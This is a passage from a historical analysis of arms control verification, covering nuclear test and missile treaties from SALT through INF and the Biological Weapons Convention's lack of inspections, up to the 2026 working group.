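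In terms of the formula, Iklé's objection is that L may be small. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the threshold is 10 per cent. If the loss is only 2, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. If the injured side merely restores the earlier military balance, L is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent. If the violator keeps part of its gain even after the response, L is negative, and even perfect detection cannot deter it.

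The response may also be uncertain. Suppose the injured government acts on a detected violation with probability r, and otherwise lets the violator keep its gain. The condition becomes

p × r > G / (G + L).

With the 10 per cent threshold, even a monitoring system that catches every violation fails to deter a violator who thinks the chance of a response is below 10 per cent. Seven inspections, with their 14 per cent chance of detection, would deter a violator only if he thought the chance of a response was above 71 per cent. Negotiators who haggle over inspections while neglecting the response might deter more cheating by making a response more likely.

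Opponents of arms control have quoted Iklé to argue that treaties with an adversary are a delusion. Roberts thinks they misread him, since Iklé took the question of how to respond to violations seriously and proposed an answer. He wanted governments to prepare to leave a violator worse off than if it had complied, mainly by spending more on their own forces. They would have to accept what he called a "double sacrifice", both the expense and the risk of a faster arms race, and he doubted that they would.

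In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them, and the rest have little reason to respond. Iklé hardly considered this further difficulty. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states had shown little interest in restoring Iraq's. Some governments also found it easier to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing the violator. But responses do sometimes work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions played an important part in persuading North Korea's leaders to make the concessions Washington wanted.

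### When only near-certain detection deters

The case for partial detection holds only if the gain from cheating is modest compared with the penalty. If the loss stays at 90 and the gain rises to 90, the chance of detection must exceed 50 per cent to deter cheating. At a gain of 810 the threshold is 90 per cent, and at 8,910 it is 99 per cent. Demanding airtight verification is rational when the gain is that large, although a government would still have to compare the treaty with having none.

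A large gain may also reduce the penalty. If a successful violation makes the cheat strong enough to resist punishment, the injured side may not be able to impose any loss. L then falls as G rises, and both changes raise the probability of detection needed to deter cheating towards certainty. An irreversible violation has the same effect, because no response can take the gain away.

Even certain detection is not enough in such cases if it comes too late. Avenhaus analyses a year-long game in which a final inspection always discovers a violation, but the violator gains more with every month the violation goes unnoticed. If the penalty is larger than a full year's gain, the final inspection deters cheating by itself, and earlier inspections only add false alarms. Otherwise, inspectors may have to catch the violation before the gain grows too large. When the whole gain comes at once, they have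 to catch the preparations for the violation.

Anyone who demands near-certain detection therefore has to show that a secret violation would bring an enormous or irreversible gain. That would have been hard to show in 1963 for one small underground test by a country that already had a large nuclear arsenal. It is much easier to show for a state that could build its first bomb after a single theft of material.

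## Missile and test-yield treaties, 1972–1990: from "adequate" to "effective" verification

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, avoided the quarrel over inspectors by limiting weapons that satellites could count. Most nuclear forces were then large and fixed in place (Chayes 2021), so satellite pictures gave each side a fair idea of what the other had. In 1972 the first round, SALT I, produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, mainly underground silos and submarine tubes.

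### What satellites could count

A satellite can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. Dewey writes that counting warheads would have required on-site inspections, which Moscow refused. The Congressional Research Service (1982) likewise attributed the limits on launchers partly to what each side could monitor. A silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or several, so both countries could keep adding warheads without breaking the agreement.

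Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or to hide weapons from them. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* points out that no treaty specified what those means were. The United States did not want to list its secret sensors, and American negotiators believed that Moscow did not want to recognise US listening posts in other countries.

SALT I also had a weakness that inspectors could not have fixed. American officials thought they had stopped the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. Soviet engineers then fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into a slightly enlarged version of an existing silo. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) called this a way round the safeguards and urged intelligence agencies to get better at anticipating such surprises.

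### Carter's defence of SALT II

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. Like SALT I, it limited launchers, but it also restricted changes to the missiles themselves, which were harder to monitor. The administration called the treaty "adequately verifiable", a phrase that President Nixon had used in his instructions to the SALT I delegation. According to SIPRI, this standard meant that US intelligence would detect, "in time for the United States to respond effectively", any cheating that posed a "significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance.

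A paper in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), written for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, tried to show with numbers that the treaty met this test. A new missile has to go through research, development, testing, production and deployment. American sensors had at least a fair chance of detecting each stage except research. Even if that chance was only 50 per cent at each of the other four stages, a programme would get through all four undetected about 6 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

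The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, but monitors who are not watching the right region may miss several stages together. A state could also skip development and testing by secretly building more of an existing missile, which would give it a 25 per cent chance of escaping notice on the same assumptions.

The revolution in Iran had just deprived the United States of the stations there that tracked Soviet missile tests. In response, the Mershon paper argued that verifying a treaty takes less precise data than general military intelligence does, because monitors need to measure only what the treaty limits.

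The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in October 1979 that American monitoring could not provide absolute certainty and that it had sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated Soviet deployments. The committee expected Moscow to exploit every ambiguity in the treaty and to continue nearly all its existing concealment. But it also found that Moscow had stopped expanding its concealment when the United States protested in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for such disputes.

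In *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), Carter's White House took the report as proof that the treaty was adequately verifiable. It stressed the committee's finding that the Soviet Union could lawfully conceal much more without SALT II. Critics of airtight standards ask for this kind of comparison, between having a treaty and having no agreement.

SALT II had a badly drafted rule on telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight. The other side can learn about the missile by listening to these transmissions. The treaty banned encrypting them when that would impede verification, but Woolf notes that the country conducting the test decided which data the other side needed. In 1984 President Reagan accused Moscow of breaking the rule. The 1991 START treaty banned encryption outright and required the two sides to exchange tapes of the data. On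 this point the people who wanted stricter verification were right, because the clearer rule removed a persistent cause of dispute.

The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to postpone the debate in January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

### Did the standard change, or only the wording?

The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective", and concluded that neither SALT II nor the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 met the new standard. The House of Representatives had already wanted to use "effective" in the law governing the US arms control agency in 1977, but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought that term was less ambiguous.

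Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, explained the new standard in a December 1987 speech, using wording very close to that of the 1970s. The State Department published the speech the next month, and the text is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

| | "Adequate" (1970s) | "Effective" (Nitze) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that count | Those that pose a "significant military risk or affect the strategic balance" | Those that exceed the limits "in any militarily significant way" |
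| Detection | Such cheating "would be detected by our intelligence" | "we want to be able to detect such violations" |
| Timing | "in time" | "in time" |
| Response | "to respond effectively" | "to respond as necessary" |

Neither version guarantees that every violation will be caught. If anything, "would be detected" is a stronger claim than "want to be able to detect". Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that a timely response would also "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This adds little, because a response that let the cheat keep its gains would hardly have counted as effective in the 1970s. It also falls short of Fred Iklé's demand that a cheat end up worse off than if it had complied.

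The administration did ask for more in its negotiations. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, said that the United States would first decide which limits mattered strategically and then work out how to verify them, even if satellites could not. This reversed the approach of SALT I. Rostow also wanted rules that produced fewer ambiguous situations. Woolf adds that Reagan's officials wanted to detect minor violations too, because a government that broke treaties at will could embarrass the United States even if it gained no military advantage.

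These extra aims mostly disappeared when the administration had its own treaty to defend. Nitze told senators that the treaty's monitoring gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting a militarily meaningful force. Woolf concludes that the "adequate" and "effective" standards were quite similar in practice. The tougher "effective" standard affected what Washington demanded from Moscow much more than what it asked the Senate to accept.

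### Sixteen years without a ratified test limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, says that concerns about verification delayed its ratification until 1990. The dispute was over whether seismometers could measure the size of such large explosions accurately enough. Everyone agreed that seismometers would detect them.

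The stronger seismic signals from Kazakhstan, which had misled negotiators in 1960, again caused difficulty. Seismic waves lose less energy in the old, cold rock there than in the hotter rock beneath Nevada, so analysts who judged Soviet tests by American experience would overestimate the Soviet yields unless they corrected for the difference.

A small error in magnitude produces a large error in estimated yield. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield. If analysts neglected a magnitude difference of 0.3 between the two sites, a lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 350. Even after a perfect correction for that difference, random errors would make half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons appear to exceed the limit.

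Ratifying the treaty would partly remedy this uncertainty, because the two governments would then exchange information about the geology of their test sites and the exact yields of some past explosions, which seismologists could use to calibrate their estimates. The United States withheld ratification because its estimates were uncertain, and so went without the data that would have improved them.

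Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway. From 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations, but many seismologists replied that the government's estimates of Soviet yields did not correct enough for geology. The CIA lowered its estimates in 1986. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. Baker finds no clear violation of any of the test-ban treaties.

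The administration wanted direct measurements at the test sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan. The American method used an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and instruments record how quickly the intact part shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the record gives the yield without assumptions about how seismic waves travel to distant stations.

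New protocols signed in June 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements whenever the other planned a test above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site for tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate then approved the treaty unanimously. But American teams never used these rights on a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union held its last one in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

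Both sides appear to have kept to 150 kilotons without a treaty in force, so the delay did little to weaken restraint. But it prolonged an accusation that was false or at least badly supported, and the seismologists who had disputed it turned out to be largely right. The direct measurements were still useful because they persuaded officials and senators who distrusted the seismic corrections. Verification may not have been the administration's only concern. Spring notes that the administration doubted the wisdom of a complete test ban and ended negotiations on one in 1982, and a ratified threshold treaty would have strengthened the case for resuming them.

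### Intrusive inspections for intermediate-range missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy comparable American missiles while seeking an agreement to limit both. In 1981 Reagan proposed that the two countries abolish all their missiles of this class, and the talks eventually produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

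In March 1987 the United States presented a draft treaty with inspections more intrusive than any the Soviet Union had accepted. It would have let inspectors visit declared bases and also places where they suspected missiles were hidden. Officials called this "anytime, anywhere" inspection.

Soviet policy had already begun to change under Mikhail Gorbachev. At a 1986 conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections of military exercises. It also let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the test site in Kazakhstan. In 1987 Soviet negotiators accepted far-reaching inspections for the INF Treaty and demanded the same rights at American facilities, including private factories and bases in Western Europe.

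American officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors worried about their secrets, and lawyers about searches of private property. In August 1987 the administration dropped its demand for access to suspect sites anywhere in the country. Nitze acknowledged in his December speech that only such inspections, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but said that giving Soviet inspectors the same access to American territory was "not in our own interests".

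Gorbachev had by then agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, which made the treaty easier to verify. Any missile found after the deadline would be a violation, whereas if each side could keep some, an inspector who found one would have to work out whether that side had exceeded its limit.

The treaty, signed in December 1987, combined several kinds of monitoring:

- The parties exchanged detailed data on their missiles, and inspectors visited the declared sites to check the figures.
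- Inspectors watched the missiles' destruction and confirmed that each former base had closed.
- Each side could inspect former missile sites at short notice, 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the last five.
- Resident inspectors watched the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.
- Up to six times a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a party could ask the other to help its satellites by putting missiles on display. This applied to bases for permitted mobile missiles, where banned ones might otherwise have been hidden.

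Satellites and other remote sensors continued to monitor everything else. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings (2016).

### The dispute over hidden SS-20s

Senators soon heard that the Soviet Union might already be cheating. It had declared 650 SS-20 missiles. The CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600 and raised their figure to 700 after the declaration, but the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. The *New York City Tribune* reported that a draft estimate for the intelligence agencies as a whole was 950. Senator Jesse Helms concluded that Moscow was hiding up to 300.

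The treaty gave inspectors no right to search the rest of the country for these missiles, and the administration did not claim inspectors could find them all. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, argued that the Soviet Union could not test missiles from a secret stockpile, so they would soon lose their military value. Nitze added that the Soviets could not train crews or maintain bases for them unnoticed. Even Caspar Weinberger, Carlucci's hawkish predecessor, agreed that hidden missiles would become unreliable.

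This was a new form of Harold Brown's 1979 "double bind". Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's former national security adviser, went further in Senate testimony quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Responding to the INF Treaty Violation* (2017). He thought even a hundred secretly deployed SS-20s would have little military effect but far-reaching political effects.

A smaller discrepancy emerged in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty prohibited the Soviet Union from possessing. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the United States learned only then that East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had them. None of the three had signed the treaty, so it was unclear whether transferring the missiles to them violated it. Baker's claim that the INF system had no known major failures is fair only if the SS-23s do not count as one.

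### Why did Washington ask for so much?

One explanation is that strict demands won real access. Moscow had resisted inspectors since the 1950s, and by 1988 American officials were living beside a Soviet missile factory. Baker notes that the two countries applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones. An administration that had settled for satellite monitoring would probably have got less access.

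A more cynical explanation is that some officials made the demands because they expected a refusal. SIPRI suspected this in the mid-1980s. It thought proposals presented as a "litmus test" of Soviet sincerity were predictably unacceptable, and it was sceptical of similar American proposals for a chemical weapons ban. Washington's retreat once Moscow agreed fits this explanation, because if inspections "anytime, anywhere" had been essential to American security, the administration should have been willing to open its own facilities in return.

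The retreat also has an innocent explanation, since the worldwide ban did simplify verification. Nitze still wanted inspections of suspect sites for START, because that treaty would limit missiles rather than ban them, and the final text included some. An administration that only wanted to obstruct agreements would not have kept asking for these inspections after Moscow had shown it might accept them.

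Some officials probably supported the proposal because they wanted inspections, and others because they expected the Soviets to refuse. The change in Soviet leadership mattered more than either motive. Western governments had demanded inspections for three decades, and they got them only when Gorbachev wanted an agreement enough to allow them, though the American demand shaped the terms he was asked to accept.

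### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help direct missile defences, which the treaty severely limited. In 1983 the United States discovered by satellite that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing north-east across Soviet territory.

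Spring dates the discovery to 1986, but Reagan had already reported the radar to Congress in January 1984. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. They let American congressmen visit the unfinished building in 1987 but did not accept that it broke the treaty. The Reagan administration said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until Moscow corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it had violated the treaty.

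This case is good evidence for people who distrusted Soviet promises. The Soviet government knowingly built a prohibited installation the size of a large office block, then misled the United States for years. American analysts also did not notice the construction until several years after it began.

But the radar never went into operation. Satellites found it without help from inspectors, and the United States had ample time to respond. It got the violation reversed by refusing to conclude another agreement that Moscow wanted. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* had complained that the United States never reacted effectively to Soviet violations. Krasnoyarsk seemed to prove this in 1987, but two years later it had become a counterexample.

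### Russia's violation and the end of the INF Treaty

INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, although the ban on the missiles was permanent. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the end of inspections left the treaty vulnerable. Russia, which had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, also came to resent a ban that did not apply to other countries. In 2007 it tried to persuade others to join the treaty or dismantle their missiles, according to *The INF Treaty* (2019).

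After 2010 US officials learned that Russia was developing a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, later explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia first flew the 9M729 more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each flight could look lawful by itself, but by combining the tests Russia developed a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

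In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. Russia denied the charge and said its 9M729 missile could not fly further than 500 kilometres. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could estimate its range from details such as the size of its fuel tanks. In January 2019 Russia showed what it said was the missile's container and launcher, but American officials refused to attend because a static display could not prove the range. The United States left the treaty that August.

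The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, treats the 9M729 missile as part of a long history of Soviet and Russian violations. The case shows that a successful inspection system cannot protect a treaty after inspections end. It's less clear that continued inspections would have exposed the missile, because inspectors saw only what was at a declared site during a short visit, and each test flight could pass for a lawful one. American intelligence detected the violation without inspections.

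The United States took longer to respond to the violation than to detect it. An article in The National Interest (2014) recommended improving the ability to detect and track cruise missiles over Eastern Europe, which would deny Russia some of the benefit of its violation without ending the treaty. By 2017 Russia was deploying the missile. The United States had detected a significant violation years earlier, but it had not denied Russia the benefit, which Nitze's definition also required.

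## The Biological Weapons Convention from 1969 to 2026: a treaty without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has never had inspectors, unlike the INF Treaty, whose inspections ended after thirteen years. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins (poisons made by living things) as weapons, and nearly every country has joined it. The Soviet Union, one of its first members, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

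### Why the United States gave up its germ weapons

In 1969 the US Army had stocks of several disease agents, including anthrax and tularaemia. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of the programme that spring. He also wanted his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it lumped chemical warfare together with biological research, according to the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Separating the two let Nixon keep chemical weapons while giving up biological ones. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and restrict its research to defence, whatever other countries did.

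Biological weapons had serious military drawbacks, which seem to have influenced Nixon most. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they can't stop an attack in progress, and a change in the wind could carry them back over the side that released them. But *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. The weapons were of little value to the United States mainly because it had nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one.

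The same review suggests that American planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". If so, the United States had more to lose from the spread of these weapons than it could gain by keeping its own.

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and Nixon endorsed its aims in the same announcement. The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons until 30 March 1971, when it presented a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. A White House memorandum in the US State Department's records describes this as a substantial move towards the American position. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recorded that Nixon approved moving ahead promptly. Negotiators finished the text that year, and the convention entered into force in March 1975.

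A US government review from February 1971, the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program*, found the evidence too thin for a confident estimate of the Soviet stockpile and described American knowledge of Chinese capabilities as "negligible". It nonetheless recommended that the United States keep promoting the British draft.

The White House was more demanding about verification for chemical weapons. When Nixon ordered a review of a possible chemical treaty in 1972, he told officials to concentrate on verification. US State Department summaries show that Kissinger wrote "How could we monitor?" beside an option to ban production and transfer. Nixon's science adviser wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with chemical weapons, so a secret Soviet chemical stockpile mattered, while a biological one did not seem to. Treating the two differently was consistent with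 worrying only about significant violations, but it assumed that Soviet leaders valued germ weapons as little as Nixon did.

The convention's wording also made compliance harder to verify. It bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so a flask of anthrax that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory can be unlawful in a weapons plant. A member that suspects a violation can consult the accused state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

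### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, as it was joining the convention, its leaders approved a large expansion. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded them that the country was falling behind in genetic engineering and that the new methods had military uses. They set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that made vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons for the armed forces. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people. The military archives that could confirm his estimate remain closed.

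The programme's scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus, and bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Much of the production capacity was kept idle for use in a war. Alibek said that a plant he had run at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to start. Such a plant is a means of breakout, but an inspector visiting in peacetime might have found clean equipment and no weapons.

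In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people, giving outsiders their first strong clue to the secret Soviet weapons program. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the plant and asked for an explanation in 1980, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson thought the meat story plausible, since people do catch anthrax that way.

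In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city, where they interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, downwind of the plant on 2 April, and animals had died further along the same line. Bad meat would not have produced that pattern, so access to the city settled a question that analysis from abroad had left open for thirteen years.

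American intelligence had suspected an offensive Soviet programme since the 1970s, and in 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of running one. But Western governments knew little about Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, blames this on the convention's lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports.

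In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union, probably wrongly, of supplying toxins for attacks in South-East Asia. Its evidence included spots of "yellow rain" on leaves, which Meselson and other scientists found were largely bee droppings. The Soviet Union was indeed violating the convention at the time, but the American government did not know about most of the violation.

President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, at first raised Pasechnik's evidence privately with Gorbachev, whose cooperation they wanted on many other matters, instead of making a public accusation. In January 1991 British and American experts, who knew from Pasechnik where to go and what to ask, visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them and denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for the work described and left convinced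 that the programme was offensive.

Soviet experts, including Alibek, visited American sites in return that December. Alibek had assumed for years that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The abandoned and converted buildings he saw persuaded him that it was real, although by his account Moscow still wanted a report that accused the Americans. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States in 1992.

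That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the programme existed and ordered an end to it. He also told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on mutual visits, but these stopped in the mid-1990s. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, so outsiders cannot be sure that all the work ended.

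### Did the treaty make the cheating possible?

The United States renounced its biological weapons more than two years before anyone signed the convention, and asked for nothing in return. Its disarmament was therefore not a result of the treaty that the Soviet Union violated. If the negotiations had failed, the Soviet Union would have had the same advantage and could have pursued it lawfully.

Harder bargaining would probably not have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept inspectors, so the realistic alternative to an unverified treaty in 1971 was no treaty at all. The Soviets had refused to admit a useful number of inspectors under a test ban, and they did not accept intrusive missile inspections until 1987.

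The convention may still have encouraged the Soviet expansion, since a secret weapon gives a greater advantage when rivals have promised not to have it. The timing is consistent with this, as Biopreparat was created after the signing. But Alibek wrote that his colleagues did not believe the American renunciation, so they would not have expected a monopoly. Ovchinnikov's argument about genetic engineering would also have been just as tempting without a treaty. The programme would very likely have existed anyway, though nobody can say whether it would have been as large.

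The treaty did make the Soviet programme illegal. Officials therefore had to disguise it as civilian work, when ordinary military secrecy would otherwise have been enough. After Pasechnik revealed the programme, Bush and Thatcher could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a promise, which is a stronger complaint than objecting to a rival's weapons.

More worryingly, the convention did not prevent the West from neglecting its preparedness. The 1971 review had called for better intelligence and for repairs to American defences, but progress was slow. In the Gulf War of 1991 the United States vaccinated only about 150,000 of its nearly 700,000 troops against anthrax, although it suspected that Iraq had anthrax weapons. A treaty that seemed to have dealt with the problem may have made this neglect easier, as Senator Wallop's theory of complacency would predict. But the belief that germs were poor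 weapons was older than the treaty and would also have encouraged neglect.

Few other states are known to have cheated. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, and in the meantime it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. South Africa ran a small secret programme in the 1980s while it was a full member. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the current negotiations, credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. This is plausible, since membership gives a government a reason to reject proposals from its own weapons scientists. But the weapons' military drawbacks could also explain much of their limited spread.

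### Twenty-one measures and a draft protocol

As the Soviet programme came to light, the convention's members decided in 1991 to study verification. A group of government experts known as VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Some can be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, tracking exports and taking satellite pictures. Others need access, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples and giving workers medical examinations.

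Each measure had an obvious gap. For example, satellite images cannot show what is growing in a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes), and a sample taken today may not show what was there last week. The experts concluded that no measure would be enough by itself but some combinations would be useful.

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had far more power in Iraq than any treaty was likely to give them, yet Iraq still hid its biological programme for four years. The inspectors uncovered it largely through paperwork, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which microbes are grown. This was far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, unable to explain the imports, Iraq admitted to having produced biological weapons agents. In August, after the man who had overseen its weapons programmes defected, it admitted to putting them in weapons. The inspections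 eventually succeeded, but they relied on powers that Iraq could not refuse because it had lost the war.

Negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. In March 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a complete text of about 200 pages in three main parts.

| | What the protocol would have required | What a cheat could do |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States list their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites each year | Leave the secret site off the list |
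| Visits | Inspectors visit randomly chosen declared sites, with notice, and the host controls access | Clean up, or keep weapons work elsewhere |
| Investigations | A state that suspects a violation asks for a short-notice investigation of a site, declared or not, or of a suspicious outbreak | Delay, restrict access, or lobby the elected council that considers requests |

The random visits would have caught few violations directly. If a country declared 50 sites, received five visits a year, and did weapons work at one site, that site would have a 10 per cent chance of a visit each year. If visitors recognised the work one time in five, the chance of exposure would be 2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over ten years. That might deter a state that needed the whole ten years and had a great deal to lose, but it could avoid the visits by using an undeclared building.

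The investigations were potentially much more useful. If the Soviet Union had accepted such a system in the 1970s, other countries could have asked to send a team to Sverdlovsk in 1980. A Soviet refusal would have been harder to defend than the claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, though it would not have proved guilt.

### The American rejection of July 2001

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the protocol's text and that redrafting would not fix it. He argued that the protocol would do little to expose or deter cheats and would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

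Evidence supported the first complaint. The Soviet programme had shown how well a state could hide a weapons network inside a medical industry. The Pentagon had also recently built a small germ-production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, partly to see whether anyone would notice. A government that built such a plant in secret would leave it off its declaration, and inspectors would spend their time visiting legitimate laboratories.

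Supporters replied that the declarations would make such a building easier to act on. A government whose hidden laboratory comes to light can say that the laboratory makes vaccines. If declarations were required, it would also have to explain why it had not declared the place, and other states would have grounds for an investigation. Supporters therefore expected the protocol to complement national intelligence, as the visits of 1991 had already done well with Pasechnik's evidence.

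The worry about biodefence was also serious. The United States had the world's largest programme, so it would have had a great deal to declare, and visitors might have learned which diseases its troops had no protection against. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the programme included secret projects such as building a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and planning to make a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain. American officials considered this lawful defensive research, but other governments might well have disagreed, and the administration had an interest in avoiding that argument. Some openness would still have helped, because secret projects like these are easily mistaken for offensive work. American intelligence would hardly have assumed a defensive purpose if it had found another country secretly copying germ bomblets.

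Drug companies feared that visits would reveal their microbial strains and production methods. Wasil and colleagues cite the American rejection of the draft as an example of the conflict between transparency and protecting proprietary information. But the draft let the host decide what visitors saw, and practice visits in Britain and elsewhere had suggested that companies could protect their secrets. American chemical firms also already accepted inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty.

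An inspection can expose an honest company's secrets and still miss a cheat, so the Americans were not contradicting themselves, as some critics thought, when they called the protocol both too weak and too intrusive. The critics' better argument was that the United States had helped weaken the text. Its negotiators in the 1990s pressed for fewer and milder visits, partly on behalf of industry, and their government then rejected the result as ineffective.

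Other governments also had objections. Daley lists export controls, commercial confidentiality and biodefence among the disputes that hurt the protocol. Iran and several developing countries wanted to limit Western restrictions on the sale of biological equipment, but the United States was determined to keep those restrictions. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which others feared would create loopholes in a ban that covers every agent. The text needed consensus, and it might have failed even if the United States had not rejected it. Because the United States rejected it first, the other governments never had to show whether they would have accepted it.

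The administration suggested national criminal laws, codes of conduct for scientists and better procedures for investigating suspicious outbreaks, but no alternative system of inspections. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year. Rejecting Tóth's text was defensible, because its benefits were modest and the United States would have borne much of the burden. Abandoning the negotiations was much harder to defend, because it left the convention with voluntary declarations that many members never submitted.

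Later events showed that the United States also had something to gain from trusted inspectors. In 2003 it told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying on a defector who had invented them. UN inspectors then in Iraq had found no evidence of them. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, but the convention had no standing inspectors whose findings might have settled the matter for countries that trusted neither side.

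### The working group and the American proposal for AI

The convention's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and has to report to a conference in 2027. It works by consensus, so any member can block its report.

By the end of the ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events. This agreement is provisional, and any government can withdraw it if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two staff members of the American non-profit NTI, describes transfer controls as still deeply contested. These export restrictions also divided the negotiators in 2001.

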